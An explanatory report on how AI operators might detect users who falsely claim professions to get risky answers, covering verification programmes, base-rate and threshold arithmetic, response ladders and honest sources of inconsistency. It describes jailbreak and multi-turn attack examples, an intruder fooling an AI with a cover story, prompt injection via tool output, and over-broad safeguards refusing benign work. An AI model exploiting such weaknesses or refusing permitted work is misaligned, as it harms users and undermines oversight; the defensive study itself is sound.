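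Neither account mentions a contradiction in the cover story. According to the full report, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. A detector that checked only the attackers' story might have found nothing wrong.

Testing their knowledge probably wouldn't have helped either. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and these testers use many of the same techniques as intruders. The attackers in this case relied mostly on freely available penetration-testing tools. A skilled intruder could probably pass any test an assistant set for a security tester, even without looking up the answers.

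Even a true professional history may be weak evidence of what someone intends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who claimed to have received bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The intruder had also broken into both companies and extorted them. If the claim was true, the intruder could have truthfully told an assistant that they were a paid security researcher.

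### Evidence from outside the conversation

AI companies now use external evidence for some of their riskier services. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or to attack it. The wording doesn't show which, so OpenAI decided to base access partly on identity and trust.

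The simplest form of external evidence is a verified account. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic requires some users to show a physical government-issued identity document, which the company Persona checks. This can confirm a user's name or age, but not a claimed occupation such as nursing.

Programmes for security professionals ask for more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version of October 2026, has three tiers:

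| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

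Individuals need a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with security certifications. It must also supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

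OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research and testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a new security model in November 2026 and directs interested researchers to Daybreak. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and planned defensive work, according to OpenAI's help page. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying it also uses identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations.

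Both companies therefore ask applicants about themselves but don't rely on the answers alone. They also don't treat a verified identity as proof of good intentions. For example, Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time.

Verification also applies to an account, which someone other than the verified person may be using. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole an API key (a code that lets a program use an AI model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The security programme requires organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would limit how long a thief could use one.

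These programmes would not help the nurse, because they are only for security work. An operator could ask for her professional registration number and look it up, but she might have copied a real nurse's number from a public register, so the operator would also need to match the name to an identity document. That may be a lot to ask of someone with a question about sedatives, and an honest nurse may not want a company to link her passport to her chats.

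Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this problem by proving one fact about a person without revealing the documents behind it. Existing systems can, for example, prove that someone is over 18 without giving their date of birth. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to records that need interpretation. Its software runs on protected hardware, which keeps outsiders from seeing the data. The software logs in to a person's account at, say, a bank or an online shop and fetches the records. A language model on the same hardware answers a fixed question about them, and the system signs the result. The recipient sees the answer and where the data came from, but not the records.

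In the paper's example, someone's purchases of espresso equipment over several years support a claim to know about espresso. A nurse might prove that a hospital pays her without showing anyone her bank statements. However, the signature guarantees only that the records came from the stated source and that the stated model read them. The model can still be wrong to conclude that someone paid by a hospital is a nurse, since hospitals also pay porters and accountants.

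People can also change their records. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a credential for product expertise on real Amazon purchase data and found that spending a modest amount on extra purchases could noticeably shift the score. A salary from a hospital would be harder to arrange, so the risk depends on which records the credential uses.

### Asking in order to help

It is still worth asking the nurse questions, because her answers can help the assistant give her a more useful reply. If she says she is revising for an exam, the assistant can explain why the combination of sedatives is dangerous, which warning signs staff look for and how they respond. This would be useful to a student but of little use to someone who had lied about the exam to find out a lethal dose.

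Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much such explanations help. They took 398 requests that look harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later says they are taking a marketing course. Another language model wrote the users' follow-up messages from a script that specified what each should do.

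For each request, the researchers compiled a checklist, averaging 18 items, of information that would serve the harmless purpose without enabling misuse. They then measured how much of this information each model provided. The averages below come from their results for the individual models.

| What the model saw | Average share of useful information | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone, one reply | 24% | 10.5–37.6% |
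| The request with its purpose, one reply | 53% | 25.2–72.1% |
| A conversation in which the user never explained | 35% | 15.3–49.6% |
| A conversation in which the user clarified at least once | 60% | 37.0–75.2% |

The fairest measure of how much clarification helps is the difference between the last two rows, about 25 percentage points, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce something useful.

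What the users said also mattered. When they explained their purpose without repeating the request, the next reply contained 16.4 percentage points more of the useful information than that model's average reply. Repeating the request with the purpose included added 14.9 points, but it raised the harmfulness score more than twice as much. Moving to a related topic added 8.6 points. Users who complained about a refusal or only reworded the request got 7.1 points less than average.

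The least useful replies followed messages such as "Hmm" and "I see, okay". Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models become more suspicious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't need a long answer.

The benchmark shows that these explanations help, but the simulated users offered them without being asked. It doesn't test whether real users would give good explanations if an assistant questioned them.

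It doesn't directly test false explanations either, because every user had a harmless purpose. But a model receives only the text, so a liar who sent the same messages could expect similar replies. On average, 13% of the models' first replies were harmful, and 42% of conversations with a clarification contained at least one harmful reply. Part of this increase comes from having more replies to judge, but the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, also rose more when users clarified (about 1.5 points) than when they didn't (about 0.7). A real attacker might get more harmful replies by pressing for the harmful details, which the simulated users had no reason to do.

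The risk varied greatly between models. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9% to 65%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose only from 8% to 12%, even though the share of useful information rose from 20% to 50%. A model can therefore give more useful information in response to an explanation without becoming much more dangerous if the explanation is false.

An assistant could take the same approach with the nurse. It could ask why she needs the information, then choose a reply that would be acceptable even if her answer were false. If a reply would be safe only for a real nurse, the assistant would need evidence from outside the conversation before giving it.

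## Choosing a threshold and deciding what a flag may trigger

Once the detector has flagged the nurse, the operator's best response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much harm would come from acting on a wrong flag or ignoring a correct one.

### How often a flag is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and Bayes' rule shows how to calculate it. Call the base rate b, the detector's sensitivity s and its false-positive rate f. True cases that the detector flags make up s × b of everyone screened, and innocent cases that it flags make up f × (1 − b). Therefore

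PPV = s b / [ s b + f (1 − b) ]

Consistency indices lack sensitivity and false-positive figures for adversarial users, so the examples here use figures for partly careless survey-takers from the first experiment by Goldammer and colleagues. Sensitivity there was 69% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 46% at a rate of 1%. A detector for conversations could perform much worse.

If 10% of the people screened are true cases, the more lenient of these two settings gives

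0.69 × 0.1 / (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.61

If only one in 1,000 is a true case, it gives

0.69 × 0.001 / (0.69 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.014

When the same detector flags a user, it is therefore right about 61% of the time in the first population and 1.4% of the time in the second, where it raises about 72 false flags for every true one.

| Base rate | PPV at 69% and 5% | False flags per true flag | PPV at 46% and 1% | False flags per true flag |
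|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 0.7 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 7 | 32% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 72 | 4.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 725 | 0.5% | 217 |

When true cases are rare, catching more of them hardly improves the PPV. At a base rate of one in 1,000, if a detector caught every true case but kept the 5% false-positive rate, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. With 46% sensitivity, half of the detector's flags would be correct if it wrongly flagged only about one in 2,200 honest conversations.

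The operator can also raise the base rate by checking only conversations where a claimed profession could change a risky answer. Few users have a reason to lie about their profession when asking for a recipe. With this restriction, true cases may be one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, in which case a flag at the stricter setting is right 32% of the time.

### How common adversarial users are

No published figure seems to exist for the share of chatbot users who lie about themselves to get around a model's rules. The nearest large measurement is from *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which classified 2.2 million logged conversations from six public collections and counted 110,229 (5%) as jailbreak attempts.

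But they counted a conversation as an attempt whenever an automatic classifier scored the user's side as toxic, because intent is hard to measure in such data. This measure would include an angry user who swears at the model but might miss a polite one who asks for a lethal dose. One of the six collections was WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their chats. According to *WildChat* (2024), its users were more toxic than those in other chat datasets, and about 89% of their toxic messages were sexual. Some of those users may have been breaking the rules, but they wouldn't have needed a false identity to write erotica.

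Even real jailbreak attempts may involve no claim about the user. The example jailbreak prompts in *ToxicChat* (2023), which come from real traffic, ask the model to play "genuine Stephen King" or an unrestricted chatbot called Peebo. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how many users falsely claim to be nurses.

AI companies publish how often their safeguards fire, which can at least limit the possibilities. A detector's flag rate is s b + f (1 − b), so the base rate is

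b = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so false flags can't have exceeded that share. If it caught at least half of the true cases, they made up at most 0.1% of traffic. That limit applies only to one rare and extreme kind of misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. That figure is weak evidence about the base rate, because Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards too broad.

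When the detector makes many mistakes, a small error in the false-positive rate can also greatly change the formula's estimate. Suppose the lenient survey detector flags 5.06% of conversations. The estimated base rate is about 0.1% if the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, but about 0.25% if it is 4.9%. Reading a random sample avoids this problem, but at a base rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one true case, and might not recognise it.

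Counts of banned accounts don't supply the missing figure either. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026, and an earlier Anthropic report gives 1.45 million for the previous six months. Neither report gives the total number of accounts, so we can't calculate a rate. The counts also include people banned for signing up from unsupported locations as well as those banned for repeatedly breaking Anthropic's usage rules.

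### Conversations, accounts and products

A base rate means little unless the operator specifies whether it is per conversation or per account. For example, if 1,000 accounts have 100 conversations each, and 100 of those 100,000 conversations are adversarial, the rate per conversation is one in 1,000. The rate per account is also one in 1,000 if a single account had all 100 adversarial conversations, but it is one in ten if 100 accounts had one each.

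False flags add up over an account's history too. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of honest users at least once in 100 conversations. An operator that acts against every account with one flag would act against most of its regular users. False flags also add up within a conversation if the detector checks every message.

Public chat logs are a poor source for per-account rates because it is hard to tell which conversations belong to the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked WildChat conversations using scrambled IP addresses. To avoid treating a shared network as one user, the researchers removed 3,099 addresses that had too many conversations or appeared in too many places or languages. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations. The researchers still advise caution about their results for individual users.

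The threshold should use the same unit as the decision. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for stopping multi-turn jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful if the user sees even one jailbroken response during the conversation. An operator can count false flags in the same way, by recording the highest score that each honest conversation reaches at any turn. With 1,000 honest conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 991st score from the bottom:

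(1,000 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.99, rounded up to 991

A new honest conversation then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, provided it comes from the same population. This procedure is a form of conformal calibration, which *Conf-Guard* also uses. Stricter targets require more data, and a target of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 honest conversations.

The proviso about the population matters because test conversations can differ from real ones. *Conf-Guard* has a language model play the attacker with 13 jailbreak strategies, and real attackers may behave differently. For honest users, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* recommends calibrating on real traffic because artificial conversations are mostly short, polished and on topic. It uses 2,000 WildChat conversations matched to the attacks in length, which helps prevent the detector from using length as a clue. But real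 traffic contains some jailbreaks, so a few apparent false flags may be correct.

Base rates also differ between products, probably because people have more to gain from lying in some than in others. Rates of malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain, also vary by setting. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) cites rates of 8 to 21% among people who say they are unfit to stand trial or plead insanity, and 20 to 50% among people seeking compensation for chronic pain or mild brain injury. An assistant that helps verified professionals with attack tools offers a bigger reward for lying than a homework helper does, although the verification will also keep some liars out. The two products may therefore need quite different thresholds.

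### Weighing a false flag against a miss

Even a flag that is usually wrong can justify a response if the response is cheap and the harm it might prevent is serious. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, acting against an innocent user costs C_F, and failing to act against a true case costs C_M. If a flagged user is a true case with probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) C_F and the expected cost of doing nothing is p C_M. Acting is better when

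p C_M > (1 − p) C_F

which is the same as

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the operator should act whenever p exceeds 10%. If they are equally bad, p must exceed 50%.

Dividing the first inequality by p C_F gives another useful version:

C_M / C_F > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the number of false flags per true flag. At a base rate of one in 1,000, acting on every flag from the lenient detector therefore makes sense only if a miss is more than 72 times as bad as a false flag. For the strict detector, a miss must be more than 22 times as bad.

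Which setting is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. In a million conversations with 1,000 true cases, the lenient setting catches 230 more true cases than the strict one and raises 39,960 more false flags, or about 174 for each extra true case. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, acting on the lenient setting's flags is better than ignoring them all, but using the strict setting is better still. An operator who looks only at the average accuracy of the flags will set the threshold too low.

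The Youden index, which Kim and colleagues adapted to choose a cutoff for bogus items, involves an unstated assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. Maximising sensitivity minus the false-positive rate gives the lowest expected loss only when b C_M = (1 − b) C_F, where b is the base rate and C_M and C_F are the losses from a miss and a false flag. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a miss must be 999 times as bad as a false flag. The assumption is less extreme in surveys with many careless respondents.

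*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a real example of this choice, describing a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Anthropic accepted many false flags because C_M was very large, and it kept C_F down by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered.

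The false flags were still a problem, and two months after the launch Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about benign uses. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. A classifier that separates the cases better can reduce both false flags and missed cases, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

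### A ladder of responses

C_F and C_M depend on what the operator does after a flag. An honest user may never notice that her conversation was logged, but she could lose months of work if she loses her account. The threshold should therefore depend on the action that the flag triggers.

The table's figures are invented, on a scale where a successful deception does 100 units of harm. The fourth column applies the cost rule to each response as compared with doing nothing. The last column applies the rule to each response as compared with the one in the row above, using only the extra cost and the extra harm prevented.

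| Response | Harm prevented if the user is a true case | Cost if the user is honest | Better than nothing above | Better than the milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Answer without relying on the claim | 60 | 2 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Send to human review | 70 | 5 | 7% | 23% |
| Restrict what the user can do | 80 | 30 | 27% | 71% |
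| Ban the account | 90 | 300 | 77% | 96% |

With these figures, a flag that is right 1.4% of the time justifies only logging. One that is right 4.4% of the time justifies answering without relying on the claim, and one that is right 61% of the time justifies human review. A ban is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds 77%. But a restriction prevents nearly as much harm at a tenth of the cost, so the operator should prefer the restriction until the probability reaches

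(300 − 30) / [ (300 − 30) + (90 − 80) ] ≈ 96%

Real operators can combine responses, and the figures would differ for every product. Comparing each response with the next milder one would still matter, because severe measures often look justified only when the alternative is to do nothing.

Logging also lets an operator measure the detector before using it. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their figure of 0.05% from a shadow deployment, in which the system screens real traffic without affecting the replies. Logging still reduces users' privacy, especially if reviewers read the conversations or the flag stays on the account indefinitely.

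Clarifying questions take the user little effort, but a liar can answer them too, which limits how much harm they prevent. Human review takes more work than it first appears. In a million conversations a day with 1,000 true cases, the strict survey detector would send reviewers 460 true cases and 9,990 false ones. At five minutes each, they would need about 870 hours a day, or 109 people working eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who finds one true case in 23 may also start dismissing flags out of habit. The transcript may also lack the information needed to judge the flag, as the nurse's does.

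Restrictions can be narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to the company's newer model still go to less capable models, and that teams with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards. For riskier security work, such as developing exploits, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. It planned to block such requests in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Such a restriction depends on the request and verified evidence, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether a particular user is lying.

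Bans need an appeal process because some will be wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans in that period. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, since many wrongly banned users may not appeal, but it is probably lower than 11%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

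### Answering without relying on the claim

The third response in the table is the most useful for a weak detector, because it limits the harm from a lie without accusing anybody of lying. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of response directly and defines trust as accepting the risk that a user's claim is false. A distrustful reply in this sense still helps with the request but doesn't depend on the claim.

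In one example, a user wants to overwrite a shared code repository and claims to have told the other volunteers to delete their copies. If the chatbot trusts the user, it gives the command that overwrites everything; otherwise, it gives a similar command that works only if nobody has added anything in the meantime. If nobody has, the user loses almost nothing by using the second command.

Lasnier and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with one trusting and one distrustful reply. The conversations cover nine kinds of situation, including claims of professional standing and what the paper calls a "shifting account", in which the user changes a detail between turns without saying so. The nurse's conversation would fit this category, whichever explanation is true. The researchers checked 60 examples by hand and agreed with the model about which reply was the trusting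 one in 88% of them.

They used 1,800 of the conversations to find a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to trust. For each layer ℓ of the model, they then added a multiple of that direction while the model was running:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α v_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations, v_ℓ is the trust direction and α is the strength. A negative α makes the model less trusting. The method worked in both directions on the remaining 200 conversations for all six models tested.

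The researchers then tested whether less trusting models were safer. They used AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which a user asks an AI agent to do something harmful in several steps, along with matching benign tasks. Scores out of 100 measure how fully the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Harmful, α = 0 | Harmful, α = −1 | Harmful, α = −2 | Benign, α = 0 | Benign, α = −1 | Benign, α = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
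| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.6 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 44.5 | 41.9 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.5 | 16.4 | 11.2 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 30.3 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 23.9 |

Lower trust reduced the harmful scores of all six models, but the effect on benign scores varied. At α = −1, Llama-3.1-70B lost about a third of its harmful score and less than a tenth of its benign score, while OLMo-3-7B lost more than a third of its benign score. Four of the six reductions in harmful scores at that strength were smaller than the margin of error on the original score. At α = −2, the effects were larger, but OLMo-3-7B was nearly useless for benign tasks.

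Distrust and refusal were also less cleanly separated in these tests. When the researchers lowered trust to α = −2, Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate rose from 45% to 70% on harmful tasks and from 1% to 13% on benign ones. An operator who tries this approach should therefore check how many honest users the model refuses.

The effect of lowering trust also depends on which source the model trusts less. The AgentHarm tests lowered the model's trust in both the user and the output of its tools. In another benchmark, where the user was honest and an attacker had hidden instructions in a tool's output, lowering only the model's trust in the user gave no protection. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the attacks' success rate from 14% to 21%, possibly because the model relied more on the tools.

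None of these tests tried the response on people with false identities. AgentHarm users ask for harmful things, and the tests don't show how much someone pretending to be a nurse would gain from a distrustful reply. The definition is still useful without the activations. An operator could instruct an assistant to answer the flagged nurse as it would an anonymous member of the public. A real nurse would then get less detail, but the assistant wouldn't treat her as a liar.

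### Screening first and confirming later

In a related approach, clinicians use an imperfect test only to decide who gets a closer look. The Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST) screens people for malingering. Detullio, Messer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST)*, combined 12 research reports and found an average sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.85 at the cutoff of six points. They warn against classifying anyone as a malingerer based on this score alone.

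If 200 of 1,000 people are malingering, the test flags 166 of them and 120 of the other 800, so by Bayes' rule 58% of its flags are correct. The test is much more reliable when it clears people, since only 34 of the 714 it doesn't flag, or about 5%, are malingering.

Suppose a second test catches 80% of malingerers and wrongly flags 5% of other people, with errors that are independent of the first test's. If only the 286 people flagged by the first test take it, it flags about 133 malingerers and 6 others, so 96% of the people flagged twice are malingerers. But the two tests together catch only 66% of malingerers. The first test should therefore flag people readily, because the second can remove false flags but can't catch anyone the first missed.

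The meta-analysis also found that the M-FAST separated malingerers from other people by an average of 3.8 standard deviations in studies from its own development, but only 2.0 in independent studies. An operator should expect a similar drop when a detector is used outside the laboratory that built it, and shouldn't choose a threshold from the developers' results alone.

Cunningham and colleagues also use two stages, but they do it to save computing power. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. Many false flags are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In one version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system without this design. These classifiers detect dangerous content, so the figures don't apply to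 detecting false identities, but a consistency detector could use the same arrangement.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Confirmation works well only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each wrongly flag a share f of honest users, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of honest users that both flag is

f² + ρ f (1 − f)

Replacing f with s in the formula gives the share of true cases that both checks catch. The table assumes that each check has 69% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, that the base rate is one in 1,000, and that the correlation between the checks is the same among honest users as among true cases.

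| Correlation | Honest users flagged by both | True cases flagged by both | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 48% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 54% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 58% | 45 |
| 1 | 5% | 69% | 72 |

If the errors are independent, requiring both flags reduces the number of false flags per true flag from 72 to 5. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.3, the number is 31.

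The nurse example shows how such a correlation can arise. One check might flag her two statements as a contradiction, and another as a rare combination. If she is actually a nursing assistant, both checks are wrong for the same reason, and the second flag adds almost no evidence. Repeated flags on her account may also add little if she always describes her job the same way.

Forensic psychiatrists commonly require at least two failed validity tests before they suspect malingering. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* required three, and classified 317 of 1,300 people (24%) as malingering. But the practice used 12 scales from four tests. Six of the scales came from the same MMPI questionnaire, and one was the total of two others. Three failures could therefore have a single cause, such as a person having a bad morning when they took the MMPI.

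The number of scales a person takes also matters. If each scale wrongly fails 10% of honest people and the errors are independent, 0.1% of honest people who take three scales will fail all three, but 11% of those who take all 12 will fail at least three. The study defined malingering by these failures, so it can't show how many of the 317 were honest.

An operator should therefore choose a second check that relies on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier run on the model's activations and another run on the text picked up partly different signals, so combining them could work better than using either alone. For checking a claimed identity, a professional register would be more independent of the first flag than another score from the same transcript, because an ambiguous sentence in the chat can't change what the register lists.

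## Honest people who give inconsistent accounts

A professional register might show that the nurse is a nursing assistant who is still studying for her degree. The detector would then have flagged someone who told the truth throughout. Honest people can contradict themselves in many other ways, and the table gives invented examples of the main ones.

| Innocent source | How it might look in a conversation | Where the evidence comes from |
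|---|---|---|
| Faulty memory | A user dates the same operation to 2019 and later to 2021 | Repeated interviews with witnesses and refugees |
| Changed circumstances | "I'm a student" in May, "I'm a staff nurse" in September | No direct study |
| Second language | A user writes "nurse" for a word that also covers care assistants | School and international surveys, mostly indirect |
| Low literacy | A user misses the "not" in a question and gives the opposite answer | School and adult surveys |
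| Distress or psychosis | A user tells the same events in a different order each time | Questionnaires from psychiatric patients |
| Cognitive impairment | A user forgets having said that her husband is dead | Long-term studies of ageing |
| Shared account | One flatmate is a pharmacist and the other a student | No direct study |
| Asking for someone else | A daughter types "my chest hurts" for her father | No direct study |
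| Fiction | A novelist writes as a surgeon without saying so | No direct study |
| Privacy | A user names the wrong town, then forgets which one | Interviews with people who work with asylum seekers |

This evidence shows that honest people produce such contradictions, but none of it comes from conversations with AI assistants, so it doesn't show how often they would do so in a chat.

### What people misremember or hold back

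Asylum officials often have to decide whether to believe a story they can't check. According to *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on such decisions, a 2005 study of Swedish Migration Board members found that their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested this rule on refugees who had not needed to apply for asylum individually and so had no motive to deceive. The refugees' accounts still changed between interviews. Discrepancies were more common among refugees with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and a longer gap between interviews. The officials' rule may therefore work against the most traumatised applicants.

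*A Systematic Review of Autobiographical Memory and Mental Health Research on Refugees* found three studies in which participants could not describe a memory they had reported several weeks before. In *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a clinician describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who placed events within a few months, although her written statement had spread them over several years.

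Accounts can also change because they improve. Witnesses in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* recalled an average of 63 correct details in their first interview and 66 in their second. A detector shouldn't treat new details as contradictions unless they conflict with old ones.

The refugees' peripheral details changed more than the central ones, which gives some guidance for designing a detector. An honest person may well forget which year they started a job, but is much less likely to forget whether they have qualified. Loose wording is therefore a better explanation for the nurse's contradiction than faulty memory.

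People may also hold back the truth without meaning any harm. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, professionals who work with asylum seekers in the UK said that some revealed traumatic events only gradually, as trust grew. The professionals interpreted this as a way for people to regain control over their own stories. This example concerns withheld details more than false ones, but a chatbot user may also change a detail innocently, such as the name of her hospital to protect her privacy.

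### Language, schooling and country

*Assessing inconsistent responding in digital and paper formats* (Konstantinidou, Pitsia and colleagues, 2026) examined over 12,000 pupils in Ireland who took part in TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science. The pupils rated seven or eight positive and negative statements about their confidence in mathematics. Between 2% and 8% answered inconsistently, depending on the age group, the format and the method of detection.

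The paper's example of inconsistency is a pupil who strongly agrees both that they generally get good results in mathematics and that they find it harder than all their other subjects. But a pupil who does well in every subject and finds mathematics the hardest could truthfully agree with both.

The researchers ran eight analyses, one for each combination of two age groups, two formats and two detection methods. Pupils with lower achievement in mathematics were more likely to be inconsistent in all eight. The odds ratio was about 0.99 per point, which sounds negligible, but one standard deviation on the test is about 100 points:

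0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A pupil who scored 100 points lower therefore had about 2.7 times the odds of being inconsistent. The published ratio is rounded, so the true figure could be from about 1.7 to 4.5.

Pupils with fewer books and other educational resources at home were also more often inconsistent, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared pupils with similar achievement. A detector that flags inconsistent answers makes no such adjustment, so it would still flag poorer children more often. Home language was linked to inconsistency in only one of the eight analyses, and that link also disappeared after adjusting for achievement. These pupils were all at school in Ireland, though, and adults writing in a language they barely know could have more trouble.

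Differences between countries can be much larger. According to *Mathematics Partial Associations with Subject-Specific Science Confidence*, pupils in Azerbaijan, Morocco and Uzbekistan who agreed with a positive statement about science also tended to agree with the negative ones. In the other eight education systems, the negative statements worked as intended. The paper suggests carelessness or a habit of agreeing, but confusing translations could have the same effect. Younger children often misunderstand negative wording. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites research in which it confused as many as 53% of pupils in grades 3 to 5.

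Adults show similar differences. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* used two attention checks. Of the people who reached them, 4% failed one and 24% failed the other. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The researchers validated the checks partly by confirming that they removed younger, male and less educated people, who typically fail more often. But a check that was too hard for less educated people would also pass that test.

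*Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* reports a Swiss survey in which 4,745 people chose between hypothetical forms of healthcare, and 26% failed a consistency test. Failure was more common among people with low education or poor health literacy. The researchers kept these people in the sample so that it would represent the whole population, and doing so hardly changed their conclusions.

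Two student samples show how hard it is to predict whom a check will flag. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, American students who identified as Black failed attention checks more often, while gender and age made no significant difference. Only 55 of the 407 students failed any check, so the result is uncertain, and its cause is unknown. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* used response times to flag students at a Chinese medical university. Sex, age and education did make a difference there, and their effects varied between mental health questionnaires. An operator can't assume that a detector that flags groups equally often on one topic will do so on another.

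### When an accurate report of illness looks careless

*The Assessment and Impact of Careless Responding in Routine Outcome Monitoring* tested whether consistency indices treat people with mild and severe symptoms equally. It used answers to two questionnaires from 3,483 Dutch outpatients, most of whom had depression, anxiety or physical symptoms related to mental illness. In the Brief Symptom Inventory, patients rate how much each of 53 problems bothered them in the past week, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The other questionnaire has 90 items about mood and anxiety.

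Nobody knew which patients had answered carelessly, so the researchers fitted statistical models to the real answers and used them to simulate patients who always answered carefully. Any simulated patient flagged as careless was flagged wrongly. The longest run of identical answers, the Mahalanobis distance and within-person variability are common indices, but they depended so strongly on symptom severity that the researchers advise against using them to compare patients.

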